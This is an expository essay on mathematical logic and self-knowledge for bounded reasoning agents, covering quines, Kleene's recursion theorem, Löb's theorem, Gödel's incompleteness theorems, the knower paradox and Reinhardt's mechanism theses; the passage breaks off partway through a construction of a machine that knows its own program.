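# Limits of self-reference and self-knowledge for bounded reasoning agents

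## Finite reasoners and the kinds of self-knowledge

A bounded agent is a reasoner with finite memory, finite running time and a limit on the length of its proofs and computations. People and computers are all bounded agents. Since the 1930s logicians, and later computer scientists and decision theorists, have studied how much such a reasoner can learn about itself, and how it can reason about infinite domains, such as the natural numbers, using only finitely many symbols. They have proved that some kinds of self-knowledge are impossible, and shown that some self-reference that looks paradoxical is routine.

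Standard models of rational action mostly omit the limits on an agent's reasoning and self-knowledge. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in. No computer could run AIXI, and it stands outside the world it reasons about, so it never has to reason about itself. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. Since the agent is made of the same stuff as everything else, a good theory of the world will have to cover the agent too.

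Limits on memory, time and proof length are distinct but easy to confuse. Suppose a program answers arithmetic questions by searching for proofs, on a machine with eight gigabytes of memory and a minute for each question. Memory limits what the program can hold at once, but even a small memory can support a very long computation. A 100-bit counter runs through 2¹⁰⁰ values before it repeats, which takes about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second, so the program would run out of time long before it ran out of memory. If the shortest proof of a statement is too long for the program to write down, a better search method won't help. The program may also fail to find a short proof, because there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of a hundred symbols over an alphabet of twenty.

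Many theorems about self-knowledge concern idealised machines with unlimited memory and time. A computation that such a theorem rules out is also impossible for bounded agents, since an unlimited machine can compute anything a bounded one can. But a bounded agent still needs enough memory and time to carry out any computation the theorem permits.

### What an agent might know about itself

"Does it know itself?" is too coarse a question to have a useful answer. For the proof-searching program, at least five different things could be at stake:

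- The text of its program. This is a fixed, finite string, and nothing obvious prevents the program from having an exact copy.
- Its present state, meaning the contents of its memory and the step it has reached. The state changes at every step, including the steps that go into examining it, and a full uncompressed record of the memory takes up as much room as the memory.
- Its own beliefs, meaning the statements it accepts and perhaps how confident it is in each. If they sit in a list, the program can look them up. If a belief is just whatever the program would answer when asked, finding out what it believes takes work.
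- Whether its reasoning is reliable. This depends on how its conclusions relate to the facts, so looking through its own memory will not settle it.
- What it will do. The program's next answer follows from its text, its state and its input, but working out the answer in advance may take as long as giving it, and an agent that learns of a prediction may act differently because of it.

One kind of self-knowledge carries over to the others much less than one might expect. People often know what they believe but badly misjudge how often they are right. A program can contain its own complete source code and still have no way to compute whether it will ever stop.

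### Formal systems, consistency and soundness

Proving anything about what a reasoner can work out requires an exact description of its reasoning. This is usually a formal system, which is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* allows infinitely many axioms but requires a mechanical method for deciding whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. A machine can therefore always check a proposed proof, even if it could not find one in practice.

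The standard system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It starts from seven axioms, which logicians call Robinson arithmetic, for zero, addition, multiplication and the successor x′ (the number after x). To these PA adds induction. For every formula φ(x) it has the axiom

φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀x φ(x).

If 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. This gives infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but checking whether a sentence has the right form is routine.

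Two of Robinson's seven axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. From these one can prove 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2, and so on for each particular number, but even all seven axioms are not enough to prove that 0 + x = x for every x. Adding induction makes this provable. The first axiom gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then the second gives 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, so a reasoner can learn nothing from its proofs. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, adding to Robinson arithmetic the axiom that 0 + x is not x for some number x produces no contradiction, because the original axioms are too weak to prove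 the opposite, but the new axiom is false of the natural numbers. Similarly, an agent's beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be false.

### Sentences and proofs as numbers

PA has symbols for numbers but none for sentences or proofs, so in 1931 Kurt Gödel encoded sentences and proofs as numbers. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives each symbol a number: 1 for "0", 2 for the successor mark, 3 for "+", 5 for "=", and so on. A string of symbols becomes a product of primes with the symbol numbers as exponents. The sentence 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, so a string can be recovered from its code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², and the exponents 1 and 2 give the string 0′, which is PA's name for the number one. A proof is a sequence of formulas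 and gets a number by the same method.

The codes grow fast (the code for 0 + 0 = 0 is already 49,916,790), but any other mechanical and reversible coding would work too. Computers use one to save text files. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ.

Checking a proof is mechanical, and it remains mechanical when formulas and proofs are coded as numbers. So there is a formula of arithmetic, Prf(x, y), that is true exactly when x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y. For any two particular numbers, PA proves either Prf or its negation. The sentence □φ is short for ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝), "some number codes a proof of φ". It is a statement about numbers, like the claim that some equation has a solution, and under the coding it means that PA has a proof of φ, expressed in PA's own language.

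Much of the later difficulty comes from an asymmetry between provability and unprovability in PA. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because some number codes the proof and PA can verify that it does. If PA has no proof of φ, it can verify of each individual number that the number does not code one. But there are infinitely many numbers, and PA may have no proof of the general statement ¬□φ.

### Self-reference without a regress

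A familiar argument holds that nothing finite can contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to include the description, which would have to include the description, and so on for ever. As far as literal quotation goes the argument is right: a finite text cannot have a complete quotation of itself as a proper part. But a program does not need to contain its text. It needs to be able to produce it. This line of Python prints exactly itself:

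```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a string under the name c. The string is a template with a gap marked %r. The second half fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. When Python fills a template, it replaces %r with the filling in quotation marks and turns the doubled %% into a single %. So the output consists of "c = ", the quoted template, and "; print(c % c)", which together reproduce the program exactly. The stored string doesn't contain itself, so the program uses it twice, once as the template and once as the text that fills the gap. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

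Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, builds a quine, a program that outputs its own text, from Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. For any machine M, it is easy to make another machine, "print M", that ignores its input and writes out the text of M. This is not yet a quine, because "print M" is a different machine from M. The construction therefore uses a machine W that takes the text of any M and outputs the text of the combined machine "print M, then run M on what was printed". Given its own text, W outputs the text of "print W, then run W on what was printed". When this combined machine runs, it prints the text of W and passes it to W, so it outputs its own text.

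By itself this is a party trick. The result that matters is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, by which a program can obtain its own text and then do anything computable with it. Let T be any program with two inputs, a program text and an ordinary input x. Then there is a program R with one input such that, for every x,

R(x) = T(text of R, x),

and a mechanical procedure turns T into R. The construction extends the quine by one stage. R first prints the text of "W, then T". It hands this to W, which outputs the text of "print 'W, then T', then W, then T". That is the text of R, and R passes it to T along with x.

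Hadzilacos says that one may write a program as though the machine had an instruction "GetSelf". For instance, a machine with no built-in recursion can compute the factorial of x by getting its own text, running that text on x − 1 and multiplying the result by x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes a program that adds its own number, in a numbered list of all programs, to any input.

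The proof is so short that it looks like a trick. Write {e}(x) for the output of program number e on input x, and let S(e, y) be the number of the program obtained by fixing the first input of program e as y, so that {S(e, y)}(x) = {e}(y, x). Given any computable f, choose e so that {e}(t, x) = f(S(t, t), x), and let z = S(e, e). Then {z}(x) = {e}(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x), so program z computes f with its own number as the first input. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene’s Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene put the result in the last two lines of a section of a short paper. When students asked how one finds such a proof, Kleene replied, perhaps facetiously, that he had just "fiddled around".

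Sentences can do what programs do. The diagonal lemma covers any formal system F that contains Robinson arithmetic and any formula A(x) with one free variable, which one can think of as expressing a property of sentences by way of their codes. For each such A there is a sentence D with

F ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⊢ means "proves". The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* relies on the fact that substituting a number into a formula is a mechanical operation, so that arithmetic can express it. Let H(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from substituting x into formula number x has property A". H has a code number of its own, k. Let D be H(k). Then D amounts to the claim that the result of substituting k into formula number k has property A. But formula number k is H, and substituting k into H gives H(k), which is D. Putting H's code into H corresponds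 to giving W the text of W.

The lemma establishes only that F proves that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value. They are different sentences, and the lemma does not make them mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against relying on the usual gloss that D "says of itself" that it has property A. D mentions a number, and it takes some arithmetic to find out that the number leads back to D. This weak form of self-reference is enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorems, where A is "has no proof in F", and for Löb's theorem, which restricts when a system can prove that if it has a proof of φ, then φ is true.

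### Having the text and knowing what follows from it

Lecture notes from the University of South Carolina describe a machine that works as though it had its own description on its tape "for free". A bounded agent needs some extra memory and time for this, because R has to store a copy of W and T in addition to the working ones and then write the text out. In an ordinary programming language, this roughly doubles the program's length, a modest overhead that does not grow when the questions about the program get harder.

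The agent thereby gets the text of its program, but not its present state, which depends on its inputs so far and how far the run has gone. People disagree about whether a quine's knowledge of its text counts as a complete self-model. The agent also doesn't get the consequences of the text. Consider a program that goes through the numbers in order, checks whether each one codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and stops if it finds one. Its text would fit on a few pages, and by Kleene's theorem the program could have access to it throughout the run. Whether it stops within a trillion steps has a definite answer, but the obvious way to find out is to run it for that many steps. Whether it ever stops is equivalent to whether PA is inconsistent, and running the program could confirm that it stops but never that it runs forever.

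Sometimes a machine's access to its own text makes knowledge impossible. Suppose a program, the decider, could correctly determine for every machine and every input whether the machine will accept the input. Hadzilacos describes a machine that gets its own text, runs the decider on that text and its current input, and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. Any answer the decider gives about this machine is wrong, so no such decider can exist.

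## What a consistent formal system cannot prove about itself

Logic has a counterpart to the machine that does the opposite of what its decider predicts. PA can express claims about its own proofs, and by the diagonal lemma, some of its sentences are equivalent to claims about their own provability. Logicians have used these two facts to show that there are several things PA cannot prove about itself if it is consistent. These results hold even with no limit on memory, time or proof length, so better hardware would not get around them.

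### Three conditions on provability

The proofs use very little about the formula □φ, "the system has a proof of φ". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Martin Löb reduced what they need to three conditions in 1955, simplifying a more complicated set from David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. For a system F and any sentences φ and χ:

- Necessitation: if F proves φ, then F proves □φ.
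- Closure: F proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Introspection: F proves □φ → □□φ.

PA satisfies necessitation because it can verify the code of any actual proof. It satisfies closure because a proof of φ → χ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of χ when χ is added as the last line, and PA can prove that this works. Introspection is harder because it requires formalizing the argument for necessitation within PA itself. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describe the full proof as about a dozen pages of tedious work.

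Like provability, the property of being a sentence meets these three conditions, as the same notes point out. So the arguments below apply to any predicate that meets them, including one introduced to stand for belief.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's famous sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and a consistent system cannot prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H equivalent to its own provability. It is not obvious whether PA proves H. Löb showed that it does, and the general theorem behind the answer came from the anonymous referee of Löb's paper, who was Henkin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The theorem is:

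If F proves □P → P, then F proves P.

Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox, which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa ...". Suppose S is true. Then what it says holds, and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what S says, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", and every step is then valid provided that F proves □P → P.

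The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent, in F, to "□ψ implies P". F then proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → P), from line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), from line 3 by closure.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), from line 4 by closure again.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by introspection.
7. □ψ → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, by assumption.
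9. □ψ → P, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by necessitation.
12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

Up to line 7, the argument shows only that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of P. The assumption in line 8 gets from "P is provable" to P. Line 9 is then the conditional equivalent to ψ, so F has proved ψ, and the remaining lines follow. Henkin's question is a special case. Since H is equivalent to □H, F proves □H → H, and therefore H.

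### Consistency

Let P be a contradiction ⊥, such as 0 = 1. Since F refutes ⊥, the sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that F is consistent, i.e. has no proof of a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if F proves ¬□⊥, then F proves ⊥. So a consistent system that meets the three conditions cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he stated in 1931 and reached by a different argument.

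A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system could prove its own consistency too. The theorem instead undermined Hilbert's hope of proving strong theories, such as set theory, consistent within a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no part of set theory can prove set theory consistent. Stronger assumptions can still allow a consistency proof. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a form of induction along an ordering longer than the natural numbers.

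If PA is consistent, it never proves of any sentence φ that φ has no PA proof (¬□φ), even when φ is 2 + 2 = 5. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ, and hence ¬□φ → ¬□⊥. If PA proved ¬□φ for even one φ, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. The program that searches for PA proofs, if it reasons in PA, can report that it has not yet found a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, but it can never rule one out.

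A consistent system can even prove that it is inconsistent. Since PA doesn't prove ¬□⊥, one can add □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, to PA as a new axiom without creating a contradiction. The larger system proves that any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in the larger system, so it proves its own inconsistency.

### A system can prove its own limit conditionally

It would be natural to think that the second incompleteness theorem is visible only from outside the system. In fact PA proves it about itself, in the form "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove that PA is consistent":

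¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥.

This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that PA can prove, □(□P → P) → □P. To derive it, let R be □P → P, so that the theorem is □R → □P, and call this sentence S. Closure gives □S → (□□R → □□P), and introspection gives □R → □□R. Closure applied to R gives □R → (□□P → □P). Together, these let PA prove □S → (□R → □P), which is □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S. When P is ⊥, R is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so S becomes □¬□⊥ → □⊥. The result is the contrapositive, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥.

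PA can therefore carry out the whole argument but cannot prove its premise, that PA is consistent. This also rules out a principle included in many logics of ideal knowledge, that an agent who does not know something knows that it does not. For provability, the principle would be ¬□φ → □¬□φ. With ⊥ for φ, it means that if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency. Together with the line just derived, that implies □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent.

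### What this means for self-trust

An instance of □P → P means that if the system proves P, then P is true. Logicians call the collection of all such sentences a reflection principle, and anyone who relies on PA presumably accepts every one of them. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it already proves P. These cases are trivial, because if PA proves P, it also proves "if Q, then P" for every sentence Q in its language.

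Goodstein's theorem, for example, states that certain sequences of numbers, which at first grow enormously, eventually reach 0. The theorem is true, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. So PA also cannot prove the seemingly more modest claim that if PA proves the theorem, then the theorem holds.

An agent that reasons in PA can still check each proof as it comes and accept the conclusion, but it cannot establish in advance that everything it goes on to prove will be true. This causes trouble if it wants to build a successor that reasons by the same rules. Gödel made a related point in a 1951 lecture, that someone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent, which the axioms do not prove. One can add this insight as a new axiom. PA together with the statement that PA is consistent is a stronger system, and a sound one if PA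 is sound, but it cannot prove its own consistency either, and neither can any system of this kind produced by repeating the step.

The theorem depends on how one writes "provable". In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser used a formula expressing that φ has a proof and that no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If the system is consistent, Rosser's formula is true of exactly the same sentences as □. But PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code n, and it can check that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1, so any proof of 0 = 1 would have a larger code and would not count. This result is no reassurance that PA is consistent, because the formula ignores proofs of 0 = 1 that would make PA inconsistent.

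### Truth

A reflection principle is an infinite list of sentences. It would be neater to say in one sentence that everything PA proves is true, but for that PA needs a formula True(x) that holds of the codes of true sentences. At a minimum, PA should prove

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ. Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent system with enough arithmetic has such a formula. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) takes three lines. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), a formal version of "this sentence is not true". The requirement on True gives λ ↔ True(⌜λ⌝). So True(⌜λ⌝) is equivalent to its own negation, which is a contradiction.

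No formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences, a result Gödel found before Tarski published it. Incompleteness follows quickly. A formula can define the set of sentences PA proves, so the two sets differ. If everything PA proves is true, there must be true sentences that PA cannot prove.

Tarski's theorem rules out a single formula that defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but it allows partial truth predicates, each of which works for sentences up to some fixed complexity. Complexity is usually measured by how often "for all" and "there is" alternate at the front of a sentence, when they range over all numbers. If a sentence refers only to numbers below some given bound, a computation can settle it, and arithmetic can describe the computation, so a formula Tr₀ defines truth for these simple sentences. The next formula, Tr₁, also covers sentences that put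 "there is a number x" or "for all numbers x" in front of a simple one. A "there is" sentence is true if some number makes the simple part true according to Tr₀, and a "for all" sentence is true if every number does. "There are infinitely many primes" needs Tr₂, because it means that for every number there is a larger prime. Continuing in this way gives a formula Trₙ for each n, and PA proves Trₙ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every φ up to level n.

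The liar paradox does not arise here, because a sentence equivalent to "Trₙ does not hold of this sentence" is too complex for Trₙ to cover. However, each level needs a new and longer formula, and no single formula covers every level. The partial predicates are still enough for PA to prove the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. A bounded agent will only ever use finitely many axioms, though it may not know beforehand which ones.

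### The knower paradox

Provability in PA is precise, but it may be a poor model of knowledge. One could instead add a new predicate K to arithmetic, with K(φ) short for "the agent knows the sentence with code ⌜φ⌝", and lay down principles for it. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that a few plausible principles for K lead to a contradiction. They found this while studying the surprise examination, a puzzle in which a teacher announces that a test will be held on a day the students will not foresee.

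Their paradox concerns the statement "the agent knows that this statement is false". Formally, it is a sentence D with D ↔ K(¬D). The version that de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023) set out in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria* uses three assumptions:

- What the agent knows is true, at least in this case: K(¬D) → ¬D.
- The agent knows the assumption just stated.
- If ¬D follows from something the agent knows, the agent knows ¬D.

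Suppose D. Since D is equivalent to K(¬D), the agent knows ¬D, and since what the agent knows is true, ¬D holds. This contradicts the supposition, so ¬D follows from the factivity assumption alone. The agent knows that assumption, so it knows ¬D. But K(¬D) is equivalent to D, so D holds as well, which is a contradiction.

Rejecting the last assumption does little to help a bounded agent escape the argument. No real agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, but *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* observes that the agent needs to know the conclusion of only one particular proof, which is a few lines long and which anyone can write out in full.

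Montague's theorem (1963) needs even weaker assumptions. *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge* (Gorbow, 2025) states it with two principles: K(φ) → φ for every sentence φ, and a rule that the agent knows whatever the theory proves. Let κ be a sentence for which the theory proves κ ↔ ¬K(κ). If the agent knows κ, then κ is true, so the agent does not know κ. This proves ¬K(κ), and therefore κ. Since the theory has proved κ, the rule gives K(κ), which is a contradiction. *A Paradox Remains* (Petzolt, 2008) gives the theorem for Robinson arithmetic, which lacks induction, so dropping induction would not avoid the contradiction.

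Montague's theorem strengthens Tarski's, because a truth predicate would satisfy both of Montague's principles (the rule that if φ is provable, so is □φ, and the schema □φ → φ) and more. PA's provability predicate □ avoids the inconsistency because it satisfies the rule, but PA doesn't prove □φ → φ for every φ.

### Belief instead of knowledge

Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief can drop the principle that whatever the agent believes is true. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a similar problem remains, and *Languages with Self-Reference II* groups his result with Montague's as a case of plausible principles that turn out to be inconsistent. Thomason's result concerns an agent that believes arithmetic and whatever follows from its beliefs. Whenever the agent believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ. For each φ, it also believes that if it believes φ, then φ is true.

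Let B(φ) mean that the agent believes φ, and let λ be a sentence for which λ ↔ ¬B(λ) is provable in arithmetic. The agent believes this equivalence because it is provable. It also believes B(λ) → λ. From these it concludes ¬B(λ), and so λ. Since it now believes λ, it also believes B(λ). It therefore believes both B(λ) and ¬B(λ), and from this contradiction it can derive every sentence, so it believes them all.

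Here the agent's beliefs are contradictory, but a theory that describes the agent can still be consistent. The least realistic assumption seems to be that the agent is confident all its beliefs are true. People who admit that some of their beliefs are probably wrong do not satisfy this assumption, and by Thomason's argument they are better off for that.

### Ways out and what they cost

One reply is that the contradiction comes from treating knowledge as a predicate. In the usual logics of knowledge, K is an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, with no codes involved. The diagonal lemma then does not apply to K, and the principles are consistent. But these logics are less expressive. Propositional logic with such an operator has no way to generalise over sentences, so it cannot express in a single sentence that everything Ann knows is true, or that I have at least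 one false belief.

Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that moving from predicates to operators is not enough by itself to block the paradox. Brian Skyrms built a system in 1978 that keeps a predicate for provability and is still consistent, because its sentences cannot use that predicate to refer to themselves. Both cases suggest that giving up self-reference, rather than switching to operators, avoids the paradox. De Vos and colleagues think Skyrms's system gives up too much, since it also loses harmless sentences such as a Gödel sentence for its own provability predicate.

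Other replies keep self-reference but restrict the principles. One option is to apply the principles only to well-behaved sentences. Logicians have found sizeable classes of sentences for which this is consistent, but it is hard to say in general which sentences are pathological. A more targeted repair is to drop the assumption that the agent knows, in full generality, that whatever it knows is true. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) restores consistency this way, while everything the agent knows is still true. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) obtains a consistent knowledge predicate over PA by limiting which axioms can be used with the rule that turns theorems into knowledge.

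Gorbow keeps a single knowledge predicate for all sentences and uses a separate truth predicate to state factivity (if the agent knows φ, then φ is true). The proof of the paradox then fails, because "if φ is true, then φ" is no longer an axiom for every sentence φ. But truth loses some of its ordinary behaviour. The theory of truth that Gorbow uses, due to Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, is consistent, but for some property it proves separately of each number that it has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it.

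A third approach, going back to Tarski, sorts sentences or kinds of knowledge into levels. C. Anthony Anderson's 1983 version uses knowledge predicates K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. The agent can know at level i + 1 that its level-i knowledge is true, but not at level i. The paradoxical argument then shows only that the agent knows ¬D at level i + 1, while a contradiction would require knowing it at level i. Levels fit awkwardly with how people talk. In Saul Kripke's example, Nixon says that all of Jones's statements about Watergate are true, while Jones says that most of Nixon's are false. Each statement would have to be at a higher level than the other, so the hierarchy rules out both, although in most circumstances neither is paradoxical.

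De Vos and colleagues compare several of these systems by asking whether each is consistent, has a justification other than avoiding the paradox, and keeps the harmless reasoning. They prefer Robert Solovay's, which includes every instance of □φ → φ but does not let the agent know those instances. I think this is the most natural reply for a reasoner whose knowledge consists of proofs, because Löb's theorem gives an independent reason to expect that gap. It is less clear that the reply works for knowledge in general. As the same paper notes, mathematicians know that PA's Gödel sentence is true though PA cannot prove it, and before 2002 nobody knew that Catalan's conjecture was true, although a proof in PA presumably existed all along.

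### What the proofs assume

- Enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic suffices for Gödel's first theorem and for Montague's, but the standard proofs of the second theorem need somewhat more, including a limited form of induction. Arithmetic with addition and no multiplication is complete, so none of this applies to it, and some carefully weakened theories do prove their own consistency.
- Axioms that a machine can recognise. One could take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom and have a complete system, but no bounded agent could tell what its axioms were.
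- A normal way of expressing provability. Rosser's formula shows that picking out the right sentences is not sufficient.
- Closure under deduction. Löb's proof applies it inside □, and an agent that fails to combine what it has proved may not satisfy it. As the knower paradox shows, however, an agent has to miss some very short inferences to benefit.
- Unlimited proof length. The sentence □φ says that a proof exists, whether it has a hundred symbols or more than the universe could store. If one replaces it with □ₖφ, which allows only k symbols, introspection is no longer automatic: a proof of φ may fit within the limit while the proof that it fits does not. Löb's argument survives only where there is room for these extra steps.

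## What a machine can know about its own program

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text. Logicians have used idealised "knowing machines" to study whether a reasoner can also know that a particular text is the program that generates everything it knows. They have proved that no such machine can know both its exact program and its own factivity (that everything it knows is true), and they have constructed machines that know one or the other.

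### Knowing machines

In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander (2018) considers a machine that lists everything it knows in the language of arithmetic, with an added symbol K for its own knowledge. The list might include 1 + 1 = 2 and K(1 + 1 = 2), "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". The list may be infinite, but it is computably listable, meaning that some program eventually prints every sentence on it and nothing else. In the theory, the machine is just this set of sentences, and K(φ) is true exactly when φ is on the list, whether or not the machine understands anything.

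A machine that lists nothing is trivially factive, since it knows nothing false, and a machine that lists every sentence is not factive. Neither is interesting, so Alexander requires more of a knowing machine:

- It knows every tautology and every axiom of PA.
- If it knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ.
- It knows that it meets the two conditions above.
- It is factive: K(φ) → φ for every sentence φ.

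Such a machine may or may not have two further kinds of self-knowledge. It knows its own factivity if K(φ) → φ is itself on the list for every φ. It knows its own program if there is a number e such that, for every φ, the list contains

K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ,

where Wₑ is the set of codes that program number e prints.

### Why no machine can know both

Suppose a machine knows both. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence φ for which PA proves φ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∉ Wₑ, so φ is equivalent to the claim that program e never prints φ. Since the machine knows that program e prints exactly the sentences the machine knows, it knows K(φ) ↔ ¬φ.

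From here the machine can prove φ by contradiction. If φ were false, the machine would know φ, and since everything it knows is true, φ would be true. So φ is true. The machine knows every premise of this argument, so it knows φ too. But then program e prints φ, which makes φ false. This is a contradiction, because a factive machine knows only true statements.

The knower paradox arises here too. The diagonal lemma does not normally apply to K, because K is an operator. But when a machine knows its own program, every claim of the form K(φ) becomes equivalent to a claim about numbers, and the lemma applies to those.

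### From Lucas to Reinhardt

The result grew out of a dispute about whether the human mind is a machine. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows it is not. He reasoned that any consistent machine that does arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove but he can see is true. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) replied that the theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To do better than the machine, Lucas would have to know that it is consistent.

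Benacerraf then rebuilt the argument with its assumptions in the open. Let Ann be a mathematician who can prove only truths, and let M be a machine such that:

- Ann can prove that M's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- Ann can prove that she can prove everything M proves.
- M proves everything that follows from what Ann can prove.

Ann can show that her results are consistent, because they are all true. By the second assumption, she can therefore show that M is consistent. By the third, M can prove this too, so M is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But M cannot be inconsistent, because it proves only things that Ann can prove, and those are all true.

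Lucas would reject the third assumption and conclude that Ann surpasses every machine. Benacerraf pointed out that the contradiction shows only that the three assumptions cannot all be true. Ann may be a machine whose program is so complex that she cannot find out which machine she is. She needs M's program to construct its Gödel sentence. If someone hands her a sealed box and tells her it is a copy of her, she cannot construct the sentence.

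In the 1980s William Reinhardt turned this into a set of theorems about an idealised mind that knows its own factivity. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the three theses that Reinhardt distinguished, which one can write loosely as follows:

- Weak: ∃e (K = Wₑ). Some program lists exactly what the mind knows.
- Strong: K ∃e (K = Wₑ). The mind knows that some program does.
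- Super strong: ∃e K(K = Wₑ). There is a particular program of which the mind knows this.

Reinhardt proved that the super strong thesis contradicts the axioms for such a mind and that the weak thesis is consistent with them. He conjectured that the strong thesis is consistent too, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. The strong and super strong theses differ only in the order of "K" and "there is an e", much as knowing that some ticket will win the lottery differs from knowing which one will. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had proved that minds are not machines overlooked this difference.

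### A machine that knows it is truthful

Giving a machine the axiom "everything I know is true" (factivity) is easier than ensuring that the axiom holds of that machine. Alexander gives a short construction, simplified from work by Carlson and Stewart Shapiro, in which Σ consists of the axioms of PA and the conditions for a knowing machine, including factivity. The machine knows exactly what follows from Σ, so it knows that it is factive because factivity is in Σ.

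To check that the machine is factive, we can read K(φ) as "φ is true and follows from Σ". Because φ is shorter than K(φ), we can settle whether φ is true first, so this definition isn't circular. Factivity then holds by definition, and the other conditions are easy to verify. All of Σ is therefore true, and so is everything that follows from it. This makes the words "is true and" redundant, so the machine knows exactly what follows from Σ, as intended.

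Carlson's machine also knows that it has some program, in the sense that for any property of numbers its language can express, it knows that some program lists the numbers it knows to have that property. This was much harder to achieve, and Carlson's proof relied on deep theorems about infinite ordinals. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* attributes the difficulty to the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness, since a machine without that knowledge is far easier to build.

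### A machine that knows its program

In 1972, according to Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, Gödel asked whether there is anything paradoxical in a machine that knows its own program completely. Alexander's second construction shows that there need not be. It has five steps:

1. For each number e, write down a theory Tₑ. It contains the axioms of PA, the conditions for a knowing machine except factivity, and the axioms K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ for every φ. It also contains the statement that the machine knows each of these equivalences. So Tₑ describes a knower whose knowledge is whatever program e prints.
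2. Some program prints everything that follows from Tₑ. One can compute its number, f(e), from e.
3. Programs e and f(e) usually print different things. If e stops at once without printing anything, then by Tₑ the machine knows nothing, yet it also has to know every tautology. Tₑ is then inconsistent, every sentence follows from it, and f(e) prints them all.
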